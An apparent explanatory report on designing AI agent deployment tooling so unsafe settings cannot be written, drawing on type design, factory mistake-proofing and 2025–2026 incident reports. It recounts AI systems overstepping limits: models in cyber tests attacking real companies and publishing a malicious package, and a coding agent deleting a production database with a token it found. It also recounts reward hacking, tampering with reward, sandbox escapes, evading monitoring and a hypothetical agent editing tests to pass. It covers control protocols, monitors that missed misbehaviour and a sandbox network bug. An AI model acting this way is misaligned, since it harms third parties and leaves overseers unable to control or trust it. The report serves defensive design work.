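# Designing AI deployment tooling so that unsafe configurations cannot be expressed

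## What it means for an unsafe configuration to be impossible to write

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop until its task ends. It runs a command or sends a message, reads the result, and continues. The deployer, who sets up the agent, chooses which tools and passwords it gets, whether it can reach the internet, and who or what monitors it. Some combinations of these choices are dangerous even when each choice looks reasonable alone, and most software for setting up agents lets a deployer write them into a configuration. The software may then print a warning, refuse to start, or start anyway. An older idea, familiar from factories and programming language design, is to make the dangerous combination impossible to write. How much safety this adds depends on what exactly "impossible to write" means and on who would otherwise have written the dangerous combination.

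### The parts of a deployment

A model on its own only produces text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the program that has to surround it, called an agent framework or harness. The harness sends the model a request, interprets the reply, performs any actions it calls for, and feeds the results into the next request, repeating until the job is finished. Joshi's account, which rests mostly on building one desktop harness, treats the model as untrusted and its reply as "a request, not a decision". If the model outputs a request to delete a folder, code outside the model determines whether the deletion happens.

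A tool is a function that the framework will run at the model's request, such as a web search, a shell command or a payment. Credentials are the passwords and keys that make other systems accept those calls. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that should confine whatever runs inside it, and permission rules determine which actions inside it need a person's approval. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats the sandbox and permissions separately because either can fail while the other works. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy the work in its own folder, and an approval rule can't stop a process that has already escaped the sandbox. The paper also separates both from the written instructions that a model receives. Nothing enforces a line in the prompt that tells the agent to stay out of a folder.

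A monitor is a person or program that reviews an agent's actions, either live or afterwards. A control protocol specifies which model acts, what the monitor checks, and what happens when the monitor flags something. In a simple protocol, a powerful model proposes each command, a weaker but more trusted model scores how suspicious it is, and a person reviews the highest-scoring commands before anything runs.

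The deployment description is the file or code that fixes what an agent may do and how someone watches it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives an idea of its scope by listing what identifies a deployment, including the model version, the framework's policies, the tools, the credentials, the hosting environment, the accountable owner and, when there are several agents, who may delegate what to whom. According to the paper, an agent with read-only credentials in a test environment is a different risk from the same product with credentials for the live system, even though the model is identical.

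### One unsafe setting, four treatments

Suppose an organisation has a rule that no agent with production credentials runs unwatched, and a deployer starts one with no monitor.

The software can accept the setting, warn that the monitor is missing, and start the agent anyway. In an earlier edition of its documentation, Anthropic described its coding agent, Claude Code, as showing a warning when the sandbox cannot start and then running commands without it. Engineers call this failing open, because work continues when a safeguard is missing or broken.

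Deployment tooling can detect an unsafe configuration after the agent has started. For example, a scan of running agents might find one with no monitor attached the day after it started. OpenAI runs an automated monitor over its internal coding agents. In March 2026, IT Brief Australia reported that less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic was still unmonitored, mainly in bespoke or local setups, and that OpenAI was working to close the gap. Detection shortens the time an agent runs unmonitored, but it doesn't prevent or undo what the agent did before the scan.

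Deployment tooling can refuse to run an unsafe configuration. If the deployer writes `monitor: none`, the launcher reads the line and stops with an error. This is called failing closed. Claude Code still runs commands unsandboxed by default when its sandbox cannot start, but Anthropic now lets deployers make the program exit instead. Refusals often come with an escape hatch, a built-in way to switch the restriction off. In Claude Code, the model can use the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, though in most modes a person or a second model must approve the retry. An administrator can make the program ignore this parameter.

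Alternatively, the tool can offer no way to write the unsafe setting. For example, the format has no value that means "no monitor", and the only function that starts an agent with production credentials requires a connection to a working monitor as an input. If a deployer leaves out the monitor, the configuration is incomplete and no agent starts. Claude Code also does this in part. The setting that turns off file isolation works from user settings, administrator settings or the command line, but not from the settings files inside a project, so a downloaded project cannot turn isolation off, though the user can. Whether a configuration can be written may therefore depend on who is writing it, and any claim that it "cannot be written" has to specify by whom.

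### Two sets

Let W be the set of configurations a deployer can write, and S the set of safe configurations. In ordinary tooling, W extends well beyond S, and the tool relies on checks to catch the unsafe configurations. In *Constructive vs Predicative Data*, Wayne calls this the predicative approach, which starts with everything representable and filters it with rules. The constructive approach uses rules that build only valid items, so W ⊆ S and no filtering is needed.

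Suppose an organisation forbids agents from having production credentials without a monitor. A configuration format with separate switches for credentials and monitoring allows all four combinations, so it needs a checker to reject the forbidden one. Replacing the switches with a single field that has three permitted values, one for each safe combination, makes the forbidden one impossible to write.

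Programmers know this as "make illegal states unrepresentable", a phrase that F# for Fun and Profit's *Designing with types* credits to Yaron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street. Minsky's example, in Jane Street's *Effective ML Revisited*, is a record of a network connection. The first version has a state (connecting, connected or disconnected) and five optional fields, so a live connection can have a disconnection time. Counting only which fields are filled, that version allows 3 × 2⁵ = 96 combinations. The rewrite gives each state its own record with only the fields that belong to it, which leaves 4. In *OCaml For the Masses*, Minsky explains that the compiler then rejects code that would break the rules, but he concedes that the type system is "helpless against many bugs". Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, applies the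 same idea when it urges developers to "poka-yoke" their tools, a manufacturing term for mistake-proofing.

Making an unsafe configuration inexpressible is different from refusing to run it, though the two can look the same on a single run, since a compiler also prints an error and the unmonitored agent does not start. If the format has a value for "no monitor", code that starts an unmonitored agent may well exist, with only a check in front of it. A flag that skips the check will then start one, and so will a second program that reads the same file without checking. Without such a value, there is nothing for a flag to let through, and a deployer who wants the unmonitored agent has to change the launcher or go around it.

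Deciding what goes into S is harder. A designer has to define it by a property visible in the description itself, such as "production credentials come with a monitor", because nobody can compute the set of all arrangements in which nothing bad will happen. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can predict, in general, whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. Limiting memory and running time makes the question decidable, but still intractable. W ⊆ S therefore guarantees only the chosen property, and a configuration whose monitor never flags anything would still satisfy the rule.

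Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Wayne describes a similar problem with data, where a rule of the form "not both of these" can hold for two structures but fail when they are merged. For example, one agent might read customer records but have no internet access, while another browses the web but can't see the records. If a message channel connects them, together they have the forbidden combination even though each agent's description was acceptable, so a format that rules it out has to describe the whole group.

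Fitting W inside S may also leave some safe arrangements outside W. In Wayne's terms, the construction is sound but not complete. For example, if someone wants a two-digit number containing a nine and picks from 90 to 99, every pick is valid, but eight of the eighteen valid numbers are excluded. Goedecke reports that GitHub and Zendesk deliberately omit a standard database constraint that would stop a record from pointing at a user who does not exist, mainly for flexibility. For agents, a restrictive format may create risk, since every harmless job it cannot describe gives somebody a reason to work outside it.

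Some bad states have to stay representable. *Illegal vs Unwanted States* (2026), from Wayne's newsletter Computer Things, distinguishes states that must never occur from those a system should not remain in. For example, an airline may overbook a flight as long as nobody boards an overfull plane. A crashed monitor is also in the second group. The crash isn't part of a configuration that a deployer wrote, so no file format can prevent it, and the software needs some way to record that the monitor is down before it can respond. An interlock, a device that lets a machine run only while a condition holds, would handle the crash by pausing the agent until the monitor came back.

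### Who causes the unsafe setting

A deployer who knows the rule may still leave out the monitor by accident, for example by copying last month's file and missing a line. A warning catches this only if somebody reads it, but a tool that refuses the file, or a format with no unsafe value, prevents the mistake even when nobody is paying attention.

A wrong belief is harder to guard against than a slip, because the deployer has written exactly what they meant to write. If they wrongly think that monitoring is on by default, a format that requires a monitor will expose the mistake. But if they think that a key opens the test database when it opens the live one, the deployment can be dangerous even though the tooling finds no error in the configuration.

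Someone may also work around a safeguard deliberately. They understand what it does but bypass it to get work done, perhaps because the monitor slows every command. They treat the error message as a problem to solve, and an escape hatch lets them solve it in a minute. Without one, they must alter the tool or stop using it, which takes more effort and is probably easier for colleagues to notice. However, any programmer can still write a short script that calls the model directly.

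The last two causes are an attacker and the agent itself. NIST, the US standards agency, covers both in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which divides the new risks into hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models that do harm anyway. Hostile data includes prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions. An attacker who works through a web page never touches the deployment description, but the description still limits what the hijacked agent can do.

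Anthropic's response to NIST (2026) describes an agent, running an uncompromised model, that has no access to email but relays a message by editing the text of a calendar invitation. The agent stays within its permissions, but the deployer has not foreseen that it could send messages through the calendar. Agents can also change the settings directly. Gertler and colleagues imagine one that edits a test so that incomplete work passes, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval that governed the tool. A restrictive format would block the last two steps only if the agent could not also edit the program that reads the format.

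### Refusal by a tool and refusal by a model

When a tool or a model refuses an unsafe request, users can still write that request. A tool refuses by checking the request against a rule in code and blocking it. Polite phrasing doesn't change the result, but unsafe requests can still get through if the rule's author missed a case or the rules apply in the wrong order. A model receives the request as language and refuses by replying that it will not help. This behavior comes from training and can change with the wording, the context and the model version.

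Joshi lists the model's refusal and the tool's refusal as separate decisions for anyone who builds a framework. When the model refuses, the framework must never present the refused reply as an answer. For the tool's refusal, rules that forbid an action must come before rules that allow it. Joshi's own harness failed the checklist item on rule order.

Model refusal matters for deployment settings because agents now write some of them. Gertler and colleagues note that leading coding agents already generate parts of their own framework code and configuration. If a deployer in a hurry asks such an agent for a launch script with monitoring switched off, the first safeguard, and sometimes the only one, is that the model might refuse.

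### What the different kinds of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence settles whether making unsafe settings impossible to express makes deployments safer. Incident reports show that real tools accepted unsafe settings and that harm followed, but they don't show how often the same settings did no harm, and any estimate of what a different design would have prevented is partly a guess. Factories have used devices that prevent accidental errors for decades, but their workers were mostly not trying to defeat the devices, so their record is weak evidence about how well such designs stop attackers.

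Proofs provide the strongest evidence, but on the narrowest question. They can cover every program that a language allows, including those nobody has written yet. However, a proof applies to a model of a system, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) stresses that it does not show whether the model matches the world. For example, a payment recorded within budget does not establish that the service charged no extra fees. Design analysis, which examines a format setting by setting, can show that a version without the unsafe combinations exists and what it gives up. Other methods are needed to find out whether anyone would accept that version.

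Controlled experiments are the best guide to cause and effect because they can hold the agent and the task fixed and vary only the design. However, researchers choose the tasks, and the models are out of date within months. Records from deployed software offer the scale and real users that experiments lack, but teams that adopt a strict tool may have been careful already. Surveys and logs of operators are the main source on workarounds, though they are limited to what people will admit and what the system happened to record. In trials of refusal, researchers try to get past a checker or a model that declines. These trials can prove that a hole exists by finding one, but they can't rule out holes that the attempts missed.

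## Incident reports: unsafe settings that AI tooling accepted

Between December 2025 and September 2026, several companies published accounts of AI systems that had run with more access, or less supervision, than the people in charge believed. The people who configured these systems chose settings that looked reasonable, and the software accepted them. Nobody was trying to defeat a safeguard. A stricter configuration format could have prevented some of these mistakes but not others, depending on where the wrong belief came from.

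### An empty list that opened the network

A network allow-list names the only sites that a program may contact. Anthropic publishes a software library, sandbox-runtime, that enforces such a list, and Claude Code uses it to confine the shell commands its agent runs. The deployer puts the permitted sites in a setting named `allowedDomains`. Anthropic documented an empty list, `[]`, as blocking all network access, but in versions of the library before 0.0.16 it allowed all network access.

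Miggo, which runs a database of software vulnerabilities, traced the fault to one line in the function that wraps each command before it runs:

`const needsNetworkProxy = allowedDomains.length > 0`

The line counts the entries in the list and returns "true" if there is at least one. It was meant to determine whether the library had to start a proxy, a program that inspects each connection and passes on only those to permitted sites. An empty list needs no proxy, because there are no permitted connections to pass on. But the code also used the result to determine whether to restrict the network at all. For an empty list the comparison is 0 > 0, which is false, so the library built a sandbox with no network isolation.

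A deployer could give the library three kinds of input.

| What the deployer wrote | Intended meaning | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network settings | No restriction | Whole network open | Whole network open |
| `allowedDomains: []` | No network | Whole network open | No network |
| `allowedDomains: ["example.com"]` | That site only | That site only | That site only |

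Only the middle row was wrong, and it is the setting a cautious deployer would pick. An earlier line of code had made the mistake easy by replacing a missing list with an empty one, so the comparison received the same value whether the deployer had written nothing or had asked for no network.

The fix uses separate variables for whether to restrict the network and whether to start the proxy. The library now restricts the network whenever the deployer has supplied any network settings, even an empty list, and starts the proxy only if the list has entries. On Linux, a restricted program gets its own empty network and can connect outside it only through the proxy.

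GitHub's official advisory, *GHSA-9GQJ-5W7C-VX47* (2025), rates the bug's severity as low. *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, scores it 1.8 out of 10. Neither reports that anyone exploited it. The rating assumes that an attacker already has high privileges on the machine and gains only limited access to confidential data. These assumptions seem a poor fit for agents, because the program the deployer distrusts is already running inside the sandbox.

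Other products deliberately give an empty allow-list the opposite meaning. Blaxel hosts sandboxes for agents, and its *Domain filtering* documentation says that an empty `allowedDomains` permits every site that a separate list of forbidden sites doesn't block. Devin's *Sandbox*, which documents another coding agent, describes an allow-list that is empty by default and restricts traffic only when it has entries. A deployer who copies an empty list from one product to another can therefore change "no network" to "any network" without editing the setting. Deleting entries is risky too, because each deletion narrows the agent's access until the last one, which opens every site that isn't otherwise blocked. Blaxel did anticipate a related mistake, since a mistyped entry matches only the name as typed, but that doesn't help when the list is emptied.

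Even with the bug fixed, a deployer who sets an empty `allowedDomains` list in Claude Code could be wrong to assume that the agent can't reach the internet. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. The agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, which `allowedDomains` doesn't affect.

### Tests that should have been offline

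AI developers test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide which safeguards a release needs. A common test is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve a piece of secret text from another machine on a closed practice network. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 30, 2026) describes exercises in which the network was not closed. In its prompt, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where they could look for the secret. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had left the machines connected to the internet without either company knowing.

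In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

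Anthropic found these incidents only because it searched for them after OpenAI disclosed a break-out by its own models on July 21. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six that had ended in intrusions. The review relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it missed a batch of them. In August, while collecting transcripts for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe.

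In July, Anthropic had judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It had told the models they were offline and asked them to attack something, so it seemed arguably reasonable for them to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. The main evidence for this reading was the models' chain of thought, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation.

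By September 9 the company no longer accepted that interpretation. Its researchers had re-run the models from chosen points in the transcripts, changing the evidence to see whether the models acted differently. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw single results from the incident, without the hours of earlier work, were much more likely to identify those results as coming from a real system. Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed. It went ahead far less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it continued in most of the re-runs.

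Anthropic now blames two faults in the models as well as the setup. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company also concedes that in July it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they had written. Anthropic built the models, but its September account is less flattering than the one it replaced, which is some reason to trust it. The company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

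Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. It also recreated the Mythos 5 exercise as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The company is cautious about how well a simulation predicts real behavior. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that a better model would have made an intrusion less likely, but a closed network would have kept the model from reaching outside systems at all.

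Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which block an action before it runs, reliably caught this kind of behavior. A set of monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because they accepted its written claim that nothing around it was real. The line "monitor: attached" in a deployment description would have been accurate for either set of monitors.

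Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) lists what the company changed. In it, Anthropic admits that the tests had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. The company paused its external tests of unreleased models' hacking skills, briefly paused its internal ones, and added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags something, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed its recent internal tests and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

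Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model itself, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. Before a large batch of runs, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, under close supervision and without internet access. The tester should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model that cannot finish a task by the permitted route often looks for another. The prompt must state what is in scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access").

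The error was possible because a sentence in Anthropic's prompt stated that there was no internet access, while the network configuration on a partner's machines controlled the actual access, and nothing connected the two. A tool that generated both from one setting would make a mismatch less likely. It could not guarantee that the partner's machines matched the setting, so somebody would still have to test the real connection before the run starts.

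### Access that was intended, and barriers that failed

Two other incidents from the same summer had similar results but different causes. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a test in which it had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

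Dangerous access can therefore come from a setting that a person or program misread, as with the empty allow-list, or one that nobody verified, as in Anthropic's tests. The deployer may also have intended the access but misjudged the agent, or the setting may be correct but the barrier fails to enforce it. Misread settings and badly enforced ones can be hard to tell apart, and the official record of the allow-list bug lists it as a "protection mechanism failure". It is more useful to distinguish them by whether the software put up a barrier at all. In the allow-list case it didn't, so a deployer would have noticed the problem by testing a single connection, whereas OpenAI's sandbox would presumably have passed that test.

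These causes call for different remedies. Misreading is less likely if the format represents "no network" and "no restriction" as separate values that don't depend on the length of a list. If a setting is unverified, the launcher has to measure the real environment, however careful the format is. A format could have made the UK institute's arrangement impossible to write, but only by ruling out a kind of test that the institute had reasons to run. Anthropic's new rules allow tests that need the internet, as long as the company and the tester can determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. The deployment description can't protect against an unknown flaw in the sandbox, because the description was already correct.

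### Settings in the training pipeline

A mistake in a training setting changes the model itself, so every later deployment can inherit it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example from OpenAI, where researchers trained the language model GPT-2 to write text that people would rate highly. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, the number that training tries to increase, so in one run the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. Because raters were instructed to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text.

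The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. As a remedy, they pointed to Toyota's andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers signal a problem and stop the line. A similar mechanism would have let any of the raters halt the training. It would have limited how long the mistake lasted, but it would not have prevented the wrong sign, which the software accepted as a valid number.

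In 2026, Anthropic discovered that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Much of its training uses reinforcement learning environments, each of which combines a task with a program that scores the model's attempts. The company tries to keep the chain of thought out of this scoring because a model that is rewarded or penalized for its reasoning may learn to hide it, which would mislead anyone monitoring the model by reading that reasoning. Anthropic traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its environments and, while investigating, found other problems in code that had built up over time.

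In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and overhauled that software. Rewards and environments now have to follow a common specification, and Anthropic added technical measures against accidental training on the chain of thought. It says these measures reduce the risk, but doesn't claim they make the mistake impossible. Teams spent the month testing and repairing the environments they had built, and every repaired environment needed a new certification before returning to training. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. The problems included broken tasks, misconfigurations and reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task.

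Automated checks were already catching some of these faults, but a person had to rule on each flagged environment, and by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer than they should have been. An andon cord, too, works only if people take the signal seriously. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and trying to make the flags more accurate. Better accuracy probably matters as much as stricter criteria, since reviewers who see many false alarms have a reason to dismiss the next flag.

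To find out how much harm such environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones that a model had exploited in training or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The comparison is good evidence that flawed environments can cause this conduct. It is weaker evidence of their effect in an ordinary run, where they are mixed with many sound ones, although Anthropic suspects that they contributed to the intrusions in its tests.

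Some training mistakes can be undone. In February, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in Claude Mythos Preview, which had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. Because the company noticed within days, it could discard three days of training and resume from a copy saved before the model learned the habit. The accidental training on the chain of thought is harder to notice from the outside, since its expected effect is reasoning that looks fine.

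Anthropic is building controls to stop its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the ones it has just introduced. This is the closest that any of these organisations comes to the subject of this report, because it involves an expert deployer, with no attacker, choosing a wrong setting that the tooling would otherwise accept. Anthropic does not say whether the controls will remove the weaker option or block it when someone selects it.

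### A token that could do more than its owner knew

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, the commercial tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its production database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when a credential failed to match. The agent responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It used an API token, a key that lets software issue commands to Railway, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the backups that Railway kept with the volume.

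Accounts of the incident differ over whether Railway offered tokens with limited permissions. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, and did not know that it could also delete production data. According to Crane, all Railway tokens had full permissions, and customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Railway disputes this. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway engineer Abdelwahab, lists tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a separate permission system for outside applications. Crane's token was for the whole account, the broadest type. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, likewise spoke to ABC News of a token with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

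The two sides therefore agree on what the token could do but disagree about whether Crane could have chosen a safer one. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the job needed. Crane also seems to have a point about operations, because Railway's narrower tokens limit where a key works, while the job needed a limit on what the key could do. A token for the production project alone might still have allowed the agent to delete that project's data.

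Railway also gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. The company had documented this difference. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for help after losing a volume on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The thread doesn't record whether an agent had made that deletion.

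When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that models produce text to fit the conversation, and may apologise because the user seems to want an apology. The reply does show that the rule was in the agent's instructions and did not prevent the deletion. Crane concludes that enforcement has to be in the token system and the API, and that a destructive command should need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself.

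Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records. The newer data still existed. Railway keeps separate copies offsite, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. Cooper's team restored the data within 30 minutes of getting in touch with Crane, more than a day after the deletion.

Railway then changed the API to match the website. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), API deletions now take effect after 48 hours, and Abdelwahab adds that backup deletions are also delayed. The company promised to review how it presents the different tokens. Abdelwahab believes that the same thing cannot happen again, and with the delay, a customer in Crane's position could have undone the deletion. But an account-wide token can still delete a production volume, and the data is lost if nobody notices within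 two days.

Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's newer interface, which has a fixed set of tools, short-lived credentials and access only to projects that the user has selected. The PocketOS agent reached the older API with a key it had found on the user's machine, and it could have done so even if the newer interface had been installed. An interface that cannot express a dangerous command therefore protects a database only if the agent has no other way to reach it.

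### How often, and what else might have happened

Anthropic's figures are the most detailed in these reports, but they don't include a rate of unsafe settings. Six intrusions in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but those are runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and Anthropic hasn't published how many had a connection that nobody intended. Without that number, we can't tell whether an open network was very dangerous (if only a few hundred runs had one) or usually harmless (if tens of thousands did). The 10% figure for training environments is closer to a rate, but it combines misconfigurations with broken tasks and exploitable rewards, and it covers one company in one month. For the allow-list bug, nobody has published how many deployers wrote an empty list.

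Whether an incident becomes public also depends on more than its severity. Two Railway customers each lost a volume through the same API within eleven days. One posted on a support forum and learned that the data was gone. The other's post on X drew 6.8 million views, and Railway changed its product within a week. Anthropic's intrusions might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not published its own. A collection of incident reports therefore overrepresents cases with a dramatic agent, a vocal victim or a company that decided to search its records.

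It is even harder to know what a different design would have prevented. The answer is fairly clear for the allow-list, because the corrected code gives a different result for the same input. A 48-hour delay would almost certainly have saved Crane's data. It is less certain that a narrower token would have, because an agent that had already searched unrelated files for one key might have found another, or might have stopped and asked. A closed network would have left Anthropic's models no open path to real companies, but in Anthropic's later simulated tasks that required leaving the sandbox, Mythos 5 was the most willing to do so of the models tested. People might also have behaved differently. If Railway's form had made Crane choose among a dozen narrow permissions, Crane might have picked the right one, or might have ticked every box to get the job done.

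## Practice in factories: how mistake-proofing devices work

Since the 1960s, factories have built devices to guard against skilled workers leaving out a part or a step. This practice is called poka-yoke in Japanese, a term Anthropic borrowed in its advice on designing tools for agents. A few of the devices make an error physically impossible. Most stop the machine or alert the worker after an error, so they are more like a launcher that rejects an unsafe setting than a configuration format that cannot express one.

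### The missing spring

*Improve Productivity With Poka-Yoke* (Manivannan, 2007) dates the method to 1961 and credits it to Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who taught at Toyota. Shingo's best-known early case was a small switch with two push buttons and a spring under each. Workers took the springs from a large box during assembly and occasionally left one out. The missing spring wasn't visible in the finished switch, so sometimes a customer discovered the mistake first, and the factory had to send a technician to take the switch apart.

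Shingo's solution was a small dish. *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC*, by Grout and Downs, describes how the worker counts two springs into the dish, assembles the switch, and then looks at the dish. If a spring is left, the switch is missing one, and the worker fixes it immediately. The leftover spring makes obvious an omission that would be invisible inside the switch, and looking takes so little effort that the worker can check every switch instead of a sample. Shingo thought that people would always make errors, but that an error becomes a defect only if nobody corrects it in time.

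The dish fails if a worker counts only one spring into it, because the worker will then finish with an empty dish and a faulty switch. The consultant Baudin (2014), in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, doubts that the dish counts as mistake-proofing at all. It adds a step without physically preventing the omission, and Baudin expects a new or hurried operator to skip that step. Baudin considers devices that add work ineffective for this reason, and prefers ones such as printer slots that accept only the right cartridge, or a food processor that starts when the user presses on the lid. These add no work, so nobody has a reason to bypass them.

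By that standard, a format that makes the deployer type in a monitor's address is a weak device, because a hurried deployer may paste in any address the launcher accepts. If the launcher attached the organisation's monitor automatically, the deployer would have less to gain by bypassing it.

Shingo first called the devices baka-yoke, or fool-proofing, and later chose the milder poka-yoke, from a term in shogi (Japanese chess) for avoiding an unthinkably bad move. The later name is also more accurate, because even good players blunder, as do experts who launch an agent from last month's configuration file.

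### Three ways to detect an error

Shingo also classified devices by how they detect an error. The contact method tests a physical property of the part, such as its shape or size. The fixed-value method checks that something happened the right number of times, and the motion-step method checks that the steps happened in the right order. The right-hand column below gives an AI counterpart for each, by analogy only.

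| Method | Example | Analogy in AI deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | A wire completes a circuit only if a metal nut is in place | The launcher tries to reach an outside site from inside the sandbox, and starts the agent only if the attempt fails |
| Fixed value | A counter checks the number of spot welds on each piece | The launcher compares the number of running agents with the number of logs reaching the monitor |
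| Motion step | A car starts only after the driver has pressed the clutch | A credential store releases a production key only after the sandbox has started and the monitor has answered a test message |

Grout and Downs quote an account of how General Motors used a wire to detect missing nuts. A machine welded nuts to the underside of a sheet metal panel, where the operator couldn't see them. When the feed jammed, the machine ran its cycle anyway, and sometimes nobody noticed until a worker tried to bolt a part onto an assembled car. GM drilled a hole through the electrode that holds the nut and ran an insulated wire through it, so that the wire touched only the nut. Now current flows through the wire only when a nut is in place, and the machine won't complete its cycle without that current.

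The wire checks for the nut directly, rather than relying on a record that the feeder has run. Anthropic's supposedly offline exercises needed the same kind of direct check.

### Stopping, warning and checking beforehand

In Shingo's terms, a control device stops the process, while a warning device only alerts the operator. The GM wire is a control device. The dish is closer to a warning, since a worker can still pass on the switch when a spring is left in the dish. An agent framework that exits when its sandbox cannot start has a control device, and one that prints a message and continues has a warning device. A warning makes sense where stopping would do more harm than the error, but if a scheduler starts the agent overnight, there may be nobody to read it.

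A control device does not make the error impossible. The GM feeder can still fail to deliver a nut, in which case the machine does not weld. If the insulation wore through, the wire might touch the electrode and let the machine weld without a nut. In a comment on Baudin's article, a reader who discussed poka-yoke with Shingo in 1989 mentions a better option for some parts, which is to shape them so that they fit together only the correct way. Such parts have no circuit to fail and are the closest factory equivalent of a configuration format with no unsafe value.

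Shingo preferred to check the conditions for good work before the work begins, which he called source inspection. Other kinds of inspection happen afterward, when workers check their own output, the next station checks it, or an inspector sorts the finished goods. For an agent, source inspection would mean verifying the sandbox, credentials and monitor before the first action. Anthropic's new rule that testers verify the network before every evaluation fits this description, while its search through 481 million old transcripts was more like sorting finished goods.

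Grout and Downs recommend the later checks where source inspection is impossible, or where people don't yet understand the process well enough to design one. This is often true of agents. A launcher can confirm that a monitor responds, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions under which an agent behaves well, so somebody has to keep checking its actions after it starts.

### Forcing functions and stopping the line

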